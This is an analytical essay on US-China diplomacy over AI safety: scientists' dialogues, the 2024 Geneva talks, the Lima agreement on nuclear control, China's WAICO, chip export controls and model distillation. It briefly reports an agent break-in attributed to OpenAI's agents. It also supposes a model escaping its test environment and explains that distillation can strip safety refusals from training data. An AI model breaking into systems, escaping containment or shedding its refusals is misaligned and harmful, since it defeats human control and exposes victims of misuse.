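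Xi Jinping first publicly mentioned loss of control of AI at the World AI Conference in July 2026, as far as outside analysts know. Writers in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert commentary, doubt that he meant exactly what the scientists mean by it. A Party journal had just published an essay in which human control included preserving people's judgment and power in the age of AI, a much broader idea than being able to stop a model that does not follow instructions. Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", which is close to the vocabulary of TC260, the standards committee. If the scientists influenced him, they probably did so through that committee.

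### Doubts among Chinese experts

The best-documented doubts in China are about timing. Zhang Ya-Qin co-founded the dialogues and signed the Ditchley statement that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". In the lecture published in March 2026, he estimated that truly autonomous general intelligence is 15 to 20 years away. His estimate is compatible with the statement but makes the danger sound much less pressing.

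Yao speaks more mildly in public in China than in the joint statements. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that at the 2025 conference he attributed the worry about uncontrollable AI to "several experts" and said people could enjoy better lives if safety governance was done well.

Scientists outside the group have also raised concerns. Zheng Nanning, who signed none of the first four statements, told the conference in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could exceed what humans can predict and control. He had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. Concordia AI thought his remarks notable because he had briefed the Politburo on AI that April. The briefing may have mattered more than all the joint statements, but nobody has published what he said in it.

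### Self-selected scientists

The statements cannot show how common belief in extreme AI risks is among Chinese scientists, let alone officials. People who accept an invitation to discuss these risks mostly believe in them already, and anyone who disagrees with the final text can decline to sign. The Chinese government could have discouraged staff at its own think tank from signing and evidently did not, but it gave up nothing by letting them sign.

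Defenders of the dialogues point to the Cold War, as the Beijing signers did. Participants in the Pugwash conferences, which brought together American, Soviet and other scientists from 1957, were just as self-selected, but they did not need to be typical to be useful. In 1962 scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, and that December Khrushchev offered to accept a few on Soviet soil. The American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many inspections to add, and their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

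Missile defence is a more encouraging case. American scientists argued at such meetings that defences would feed the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument in 1967, but five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Cost and politics were major reasons for the treaty, so it is uncertain how much the scientists contributed.

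Judging by Pugwash, a small group can prepare a workable idea for governments to adopt when they want one, but this takes years, and the London signers expected serious harm within a year. The physicists also had the advantage that states owned the weapons. As Edelman points out, no state has a monopoly on AI, so a government that the scientists persuaded would still have to get its companies to cooperate.

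## The first government talks, 2023 to 2024

Between the scientists' meetings in Beijing and Venice in 2024, officials from the two governments held their first talks on AI. They met once, in Geneva on 14 May, and agreed on very little. Six months later their presidents agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until 2026.

### Woodside

In November 2023, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed to hold the talks. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which says the risks of advanced systems need to be addressed through government talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced the same agreement in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment called the result modest and noted that the form and content of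 the talks were unclear.

The Americans had pushed for the talks. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave them a "cold shoulder", partly because of US export controls. Beijing agreed to talk after seeing that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside.

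Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times he believes that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were sincere about the need to cooperate but felt far less urgency than the Americans (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). His account is compatible with Gewirtz's, because a leader who thinks a danger is real but distant has good reason to accept talks that have no downside and little reason to hurry them.

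### The meeting in Geneva

The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours. The table compares the delegations and what each government said afterwards, based on the White House (2024) and a Chinese foreign ministry account that Geopolitechs translated.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting technology envoy | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
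| Other agencies | Commerce Department | The internet regulator (CAC), the planning commission, the science and industry ministries, the Party's foreign affairs office |
| What it wanted from AI governance | Safe and trustworthy systems, and a global consensus on that basis | A global framework, with the United Nations in the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on Chinese AI |
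| What should follow | Open lines of communication | Carrying out what the presidents agreed in California |

Only the American statement mentions misuse by China, and only the Chinese account mentions China's protest about restrictions.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the delegations, saying the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Yang's job supports this account, since his department manages relations with the United States. Geopolitechs inferred at the time that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of that relationship, with AI safety a secondary concern.

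But China's delegation also included the CAC, which writes the country's binding AI rules, and the industry ministry, whose think tank tests models. The Asia Society analysts think both delegations were short of technical expertise, which contradicts Singer's description of the Americans. The official lists give agencies, not every attendee, so they cannot settle the disagreement. They do show that neither government put its arms control officials in charge.

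The two sides' agendas differed more than their delegations did. Before the meeting, an American official told The Washington Post that the focus was on how each side defined risk and safety. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. According to Singer, the United States rejected a "chips for safety" trade in 2024, under which it would have eased chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. After that, the Chinese delegation could expect to gain little from discussing at length the dangers that worried the Americans.

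The Geneva meeting was a poor guide to what Chinese specialists believed about loss of control, and an American who left thinking that China did not care about it would have been partly wrong. Four months later TC260, the CAC's standards committee, included loss of control in its first framework. The CAC had attended the meeting, but its technical advisers either had no say in what the delegation told the Americans or had not yet persuaded anyone senior.

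Opinions of the meeting vary. Ryan Hass, who worked on China in the Obama White House, called it "shambolic" on the Brookings podcast and said the two sides arrived with different expectations. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that it produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work. One of these may have involved nuclear weapons. The Japan Times reported that both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from starting a war, and the day before the meeting, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that Washington was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

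### One sentence on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, for the last time during Biden's presidency. According to the White House account, they agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The sentence covers only one decision, which neither president wanted to hand to a machine, and the danger is easy to understand without any theory of how AI might develop. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" to do with nuclear weapons or AI, and said they needed to start somewhere.

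The sentence also required hardly any trust, unlike an assurance game, in which a government holds back only if it expects the other to do the same. The United States would want a human in charge of its missiles even if it were certain that China had automated its own, because a computer that launched American missiles by mistake would be a catastrophe for Americans. But a country that alone accepted a limit on frontier AI would fall behind, so Lima is weak evidence that the two governments could agree on one.

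A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack may want an automated system that could retaliate even after its leaders were dead. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic one in the 1980s. China has more reason for that fear than the United States does, since it has about 500 warheads to the American 3,708, according to figures cited by RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore. The Americans therefore learn something from China's promise to keep humans in control.

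The agreement was also harder to reach than it looks. Sullivan writes that the negotiation took more than a year. China is generally sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing meant that Beijing had to take a different position from Moscow. A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a document in Seoul on AI and nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain what had changed Beijing's mind.

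The Chinese Foreign Ministry's first account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but omits two others in the American text, on the risks of AI systems and on caution in military AI. Its fuller account a few hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes both. Beijing had evidently accepted the two sentences but did not think they belonged in the main announcement.

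### What the sentence left out

The presidents did not define "control." If an AI system reported incoming missiles and recommended a counterstrike, a president with six minutes to decide might approve it. A human would have made the decision, as the sentence requires, but based only on the system's report and recommendation.

The agreement's text covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though people often describe it as broader. The Los Angeles Times reported that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would include warning and communication systems. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes a promise not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic,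 according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He would prefer to add detailed rules for assessing the risks and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

Because "control" is undefined, the two governments could argue about its meaning after an accident, as they could about "intent" in an earlier agreement. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online "with the intent" of helping its companies compete. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

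The Lima sentence does not provide for verification. Neither military would let the other examine its command centre software, which is among its most closely guarded secrets. Verification matters less while both governments want human control for their own reasons, but it would become important if either came to believe that only an automatic response could save its arsenal.

The agreement also sets no rules for conventional weapons. The presidents said only that the two countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which leaves open whether a drone may choose its own target. A clash near Taiwan between drones that do could still leave both leaders deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, with less time to think.

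### Why there was no second meeting

The delay in holding a second round of AI talks began under Biden. When Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing in August 2024, they agreed to hold the round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House account mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk, and neither government named a date. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that the United States hosted a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco a few months after the Geneva talks and did not invite China.

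Sullivan says he advised Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". Gewirtz remembers Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocking the idea of AI safety. He thinks this ruled out talks, since the United States itself no longer wanted them. For most of 2025, the two governments' negotiations on AI were about chips and computing power.

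The Asia Society analysts think the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration mainly because generalists ran it, rather than institutions that could test frontier models and had authority over them. The survival of the Commerce Department's testing centre, under a new name, gives this view some support. But the centre could not have negotiated with China against the White House's wishes. The new administration's lack of interest is the simpler explanation, and probably the better one for 2025. The Asia Society's argument better explains why Biden's officials left so little for anyone to continue.

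The two governments also moved further apart on the United Nations' role in governing AI. At a Security Council session in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the same session that AI must stay under human control and that countries should cooperate to keep it from terrorists. AI Safety in China, which reported both speeches, read Ma's as a sign that China was willing to coordinate on those dangers.

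A few weeks later Xi met Trump in South Korea and said the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. The American side did not acknowledge discussing AI, and the official accounts were mostly about trade. In 2023, by contrast, American officials had raised the subject with reluctant Chinese counterparts.

Xi risked little with his remark. He named no danger, proposed no meeting, and could be fairly sure that Trump would not ask him for anything specific. Chinese experts soon asked for more. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, and in February Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. In May, the presidents agreed to restart the talks.

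### Lessons the participants drew

Hass concludes that diplomats should agree on the agenda, and on what each side expects, before the delegations meet. This would have prevented some of the confusion in Geneva, but it could not have made the Chinese less interested in export controls.

Former American officials disagree about what they heard there. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders really found loss of control abstract, because they were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at most tasks. He also says they "naturally" treat any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in such AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China's lag behind the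 United States is not a strategic choice.

If Sullivan is right, evidence of the danger should make Beijing more willing to cooperate. But further evidence might change little if Remler is right that Beijing already understood the danger and was bargaining. TC260's framework shows that some Chinese officials understood the danger by September 2024, but it doesn't show whether the delegates in Geneva did.

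Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese observers doubt how long any American commitment would last, since Congress or a later president could undo it. They got a good example in 2025, when a dialogue that Biden had asked for lapsed within months of his leaving office, though China had not broken any promise. Some also fear that if China accepted constraints, a future administration would use them to accuse it of breaking the rules.

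Some American arguments for dialogue would not reassure Chinese officials who suspect a trap. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, supports dialogue because it shows the United States where China is going with AI. She also asks, in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), whether Americans want to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

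Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China to rate twelve possible topics for AI talks. They gave a better than even chance of progress to only two, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Six people who work on AI safety or take part in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The former officials' caution is understandable, since a year of negotiation had produced one sentence, but both groups were tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts.

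## China's proposals for global AI governance

While its talks with Washington stalled, China promoted its ideas about AI internationally. It began with a list of principles in 2023 and had founded an international organisation by July 2026. All these proposals cover safety, and they often include an objection to American export controls.

### From principles to an action plan

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative calls on governments to keep AI under human control, test AI systems and grade them by risk. It opposes blocs and monopolies that obstruct other countries' AI, and proposes talks at the United Nations on a new body to govern AI. To comply, most governments would have had to build testing systems from nothing, and the United States would have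 had to drop its chip export controls, which Beijing can't have expected.

Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signers accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. In practice they only had to keep studying the risks and meet again. Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice minister who attended, told the summit that countries of every size had an equal right to develop and use AI.

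China was more selective after that about which statements it signed. It took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement, which promised work on thresholds for severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, it signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Beijing may be more willing to describe dangers and share benefits than to accept limits drafted by Western governments, though three summits are not much evidence.

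Premier Li Qiang presented the thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Its safety proposals are more specific than the Initiative's. According to Concordia AI, they include shared platforms for mutually recognised tests, a global framework for sharing information about threats, ways of tracing misuse, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. To share threat information, governments would have to disclose details of attacks and model failures that companies and intelligence agencies normally keep secret. But the plan came out in the name of the conference where Li presented it, and no Chinese agency is publicly responsible for carrying it out.

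The plan also urged the UN to launch a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. According to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai by Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), the panel now has 40 experts and the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. China deserves only part of the credit, because UN members had agreed in principle in 2024 to create both.

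### Xi at the World AI Conference

Li opened the World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025. Xi attended in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS points out in DigiChina's forum that foreigners had previously known Xi's fullest remarks on AI only from summaries of closed Politburo sessions. This time Beijing published the full text of his remarks.

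Xi's speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), makes four main points, one of them about risk. He repeats the requests he made to the Politburo in 2025, this time to keep AI "always under human control", and near the end of the speech he calls for better measures against loss of control. But he finishes his point about risk by opposing countries that overextend the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above everyone else's. He does not name the United States, but American export controls are the obvious target.

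He was most specific about development, while none of his requests on safety came with a number or a date. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, set up centres for applying AI with six regional blocs, and give 30 countries access to a weather warning system. China can deliver all of this without anyone else's consent, and outsiders can check whether it has.

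Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group still sees a change, writing in the same forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of such speeches or mention it in passing. She thinks safety now gets more prominence because Chinese models are approaching the frontier and a country that wants to lead has to respond to other countries' fears. On that reading, the speech was partly a sales pitch to governments that might adopt Chinese models. It could still have some effect, because a buyer who was promised controllable AI can complain if a model breaks out of its test environment.

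### WAICO's members and tasks

The day before the speech, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed in 2025. WAICO, which will be based in Shanghai, is independent of the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the founders as China, twelve other Asian countries, ten African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The signatories included Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. Two weeks later Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets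 with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total of 37 is about a fifth of the UN's membership.

Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement gives WAICO four purposes and six functions, which the table sorts roughly by subject.

| | Task | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop human-centred AI that is available to all | Access |
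| Purpose | Widen cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment | Access |
| Purpose | Narrow the AI divide between countries | Access |
| Purpose | Deal jointly with risks and promote safe, secure and ethical AI | Safety |
| Function | Match members that need AI with members that can supply it | Access |
| Function | Help members build skills and capacity | Access |
| Function | Align strategies, rules and technical standards | Either |
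| Function | Cooperate on research and open-source AI | Access |
| Function | Promote global governance in step with the UN | Either |
| Function | Work with other international organisations | Either |

Six of the ten tasks are mainly about access to technology and one is mainly about safety. The other three could serve either purpose, depending on what members choose. For instance, aligning technical standards might mean creating a common test for dangerous hacking ability or a common format for connecting Chinese models to government software. The agreement covers only civilian AI, so it cannot add to the presidents' statement on nuclear weapons or set rules for military drones.

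Members, too, seem most interested in access. Six members of the RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, signed. The RCC's announcement, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), lists WAICO's main functions as common standards, interoperability and open source. At the conference, Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister warned about online fraud and human trafficking rather than risks from frontier models.

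### How WAICO would decide

WAICO has two organs, a Council of all its members and a Secretariat. The Council elects a chairperson at its yearly session, with some consideration for regional balance. Its quorum is two-thirds of members, and it tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of those voting. With 29 members, 20 could meet and 14 could carry a decision (Magliveras says 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3). The two-thirds rule gives China no veto, but China will not often need one because it provides the headquarters and many of the models.

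The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it. Magliveras worries that if other countries are slow to ratify, two of the three members would form a quorum, and one vote could then be enough to pass a decision if the other member abstained.

Members will pay yearly contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which puts countries into classes. WAICO may also take money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort WAICO's aims. A Chinese AI developer could therefore help fund the body that aligns standards for its customers. Any state may apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

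Neither organ is a laboratory or an inspectorate, but the Council could presumably create one, since it can set up subsidiary bodies. Magliveras also thinks WAICO could adopt binding principles without a new treaty. If the Council required members to test frontier models for weapons knowledge before release, China would have accepted an international duty that its own regulations do not appear to impose. Washington would learn far more from that than from the charter's single clause on risk.

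### Development first, and rules at the UN

Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University give the fullest version of the Chinese argument. They argue that a few countries and companies control the computing power, data, models and standards, and that everyone else may be left supplying data, buying products and following rules that others wrote. Poor countries therefore need AI of their own before they can have any real say in governing it. They also need it for safety, because a government without computers or trained staff cannot test the models its hospitals use. The team wants cooperation to cover safety testing tools as well as computing centres and training in local languages.

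China argues that AI rules should be made at the UN because every state has a seat there. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) suggests a more self-interested reason, that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN. China does have support there. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and China and Zambia lead a group of about eighty countries and UN bodies that promotes the same goal. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the WAICO signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and saying that AI cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies.

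The last part of the argument is that governments must not use safety as a pretext for withholding technology. At the Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister said the top priority was to keep human judgment and control over AI, and Pakistan also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reads the warning as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls, or on rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones. Pakistan was not neutral, having signed WAICO's agreement in July, but the complaint makes sense for any country that has to buy its AI from abroad.

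At the same meeting, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the council that his staff had used an open Chinese model to defend themselves during the break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer, after the safeguards on closed American models blocked their requests. Such models also have commercial appeal. According to the Fudan report, a Malaysian company runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips, and a national AI laboratory there has adapted Z.AI's models for local use.

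The principle is hard to apply to a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands, because withholding the model is the safety measure. Z.AI did this when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3, which delayed access for everyone, including governments such as Pakistan's. Beijing has also introduced its own export controls on AI. The dispute is therefore about which refusals are justified and who decides, and Xi's speech does not include a test for telling a sensible precaution from an overstretched one.

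China's commitment to the UN also has limits. In 2025 it joined the other BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, in a declaration against fragmented and duplicate bodies for governing AI. A year later it founded a new body, WAICO, outside the UN. Defenders can reply that WAICO's charter commits it to working towards convergence with the UN, and that the UN's own dialogue cannot make binding rules. Magliveras, who is scathing about the UN's record on AI, thinks this weakness gives WAICO an opportunity.

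### The American answer

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser had told the Security Council much the same a year earlier. The administration has focused on exports instead. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, a White House adviser said the aim was for the world to use American chips and models. Basu notes that the only diplomatic goal in the administration's AI plan is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and that the plan sets out no programme of its own.

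The US government is more willing to talk to China bilaterally than in global forums. The same week as Trump's speech, the Treasury secretary proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents. Anthropic's chief executive asked the UN Security Council to extend such alerts to all countries.

This preference has a better justification than Trump's slogan. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, so most of WAICO's members could vote for strict limits on frontier models, or for none, with little effect on themselves. A council that would seat Russia and Iran is also a poor place to discuss in detail how models help with hacking or biological weapons, and two governments can keep a secret more easily than 37. But an agreement between the two would not bind people in other countries who have already downloaded a model, and governments that had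 no part in it might see it as a cartel.

Two days after his UN speech, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He added that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. China has proposed new laws, risk testing and emergency systems, so Trump was wrong about at least its stated position. An American official who relied on his description would underestimate how much Beijing might be willing to discuss.

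### Does WAICO compete with safety coordination?

In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She says Chinese attempts to found such organisations have mostly disappointed, but this offer is more attractive than most. Basu expects Beijing to use WAICO to settle common positions before UN meetings. He wrote two months before the signing, when developing countries had not yet endorsed the plan. Many have since joined, but, as he argued, they prefer to deal with several powers and rarely adopt all of one side's views.

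WAICO's standards could damage safety work. If its members adopted Chinese tests and American allies used different ones, a model might pass in Jakarta and fail in London for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it was. This would make it harder to arrange the mutual recognition of tests proposed in the Action Plan.

An emphasis on access need not undermine safety, however. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 recognised its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and in return countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a draft, which other countries then negotiated over. China denounced the result as a superpower plot and joined only in 1992. The United States and China could similarly draft an AI agreement and promise access to the technology to persuade other countries to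 join. WAICO in its present form offers access without requiring any comparable restraint.

The claim that WAICO gives China a stake in common rules is therefore mostly a prediction. Because China hosts WAICO, a disaster caused by a Chinese model would embarrass it in front of 36 partners. But the charter puts no safety duty on Chinese developers, and China gains influence from WAICO whether or not the organization ever discusses loss of control.

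Beijing evidently doesn't regard WAICO as a substitute for talks with Washington, since China's commerce ministry announced a first round of AI dialogue with the United States ten weeks after the WAICO signing. WAICO and the talks are more likely to conflict over open weights. If the United States and China agreed to delay publishing the weights of dangerous models, WAICO's members would be among the first to go without them, and Beijing would have to explain the delay to governments it had promised open technology.

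## Chip controls, distillation and the dispute over slowing AI

Chinese officials usually raise American chip controls when they discuss AI safety, and many Americans suspect that the controls are their main concern. The two countries also disagree about whether Chinese companies may train their models on the outputs of American models. These disputes affect how each side interprets the other's safety proposals. In a September 2026 essay, the head of Anthropic proposed slowing AI down with Chinese help and also asked Washington to keep holding China back. Chinese commentators responded mostly to his request to Washington.

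### What Chinese companies cannot buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China since October 2022 to keep Chinese companies short of the computing power that frontier models need. The rules have changed often. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rules, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system covering chips and some model weights at the end of its term. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

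Trump also reopened part of the Chinese market. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell China its H200, then one generation behind its best chips, if the US government got 25% of the proceeds. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 let officials approve such sales case by case for chips below a performance limit. Nvidia still could not sell China its best chips, and it could ship no more than half as many of the permitted chips there as to customers in the United States.

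Washington loosened this control in exchange for money and calmer trade relations, without asking for any promise about AI safety. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that trade talks are the place to bargain over chips.

### What they can still rent

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. A data centre in Malaysia could import the chips and sell time on them over the internet to a developer in Beijing. Members of Congress who wanted tighter rules complained that the controls covered shipping a chip but not using it from abroad.

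A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, and about 760 H200s would reach it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips of roughly the same speed, or about 2.7 times the threshold. Small Chinese customers can go on renting, but the rule would cover a developer that wanted to train a competitive model abroad. The bureau counts connected data centres together, so splitting the work between them would not avoid the rule. Data centres that were already over the threshold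 have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The bureau also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American, because it fears smugglers will send them on to China. Indonesia and Brazil helped found WAICO in July, so Beijing can tell its partners there that American controls affect them too.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury, which also leads the AI dialogue with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too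 late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. How strictly Washington applies the controls evidently depends partly on relations between the two presidents.

### How distillation works

Chip controls do not stop a company from learning from a rival's finished model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, such as programming problems, and discards answers that fail a check, such as code that does not run. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, so the student learns the teacher's methods as well as its conclusions. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's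 own attempts. The developer needs only an account to use the teacher this way and does not need access to its weights.

DeepSeek showed how well distillation works in its paper on R1. It trained a much smaller Qwen model on about 800,000 examples from its larger models, and the small model then solved 73% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The same small model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

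Distillation is common and is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies with majority Chinese owners anywhere in the world, according to Senate testimony by Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. There were twenty times as many exchanges as examples in DeepSeek's experiment, although the companies may not have trained on all of them.

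On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Washington called the efforts "aggressive, malicious", ABC News reported, and Beijing replied that the United States wanted to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry". In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is standard, but using it can still violate the terms on which a company bought access to a model.

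### How much distillation explains

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cites a Stanford estimate that the best American models outperform the best Chinese ones by only 2.7%. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

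The R1 experiment suggests that both views are partly right. Distillation cheaply gave a small model skills that a larger one already had. But DeepSeek first needed a good base model, which takes chips and engineering to build, and a student model trained on a teacher's answers is unlikely to become much better than the teacher. Anthropic itself blames smuggled chips and rented computing power as well as distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Benchmark scores may also overstate a distilled model's ability, because a developer can ask the teacher questions that resemble the test.

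Distillation can also weaken safety, because a developer can remove the teacher model's refusals from the collected answers before training the student. The student may then learn how to find a flaw in a bank's software without learning to refuse requests to exploit it.

### Amodei's case for slowing down and holding China back

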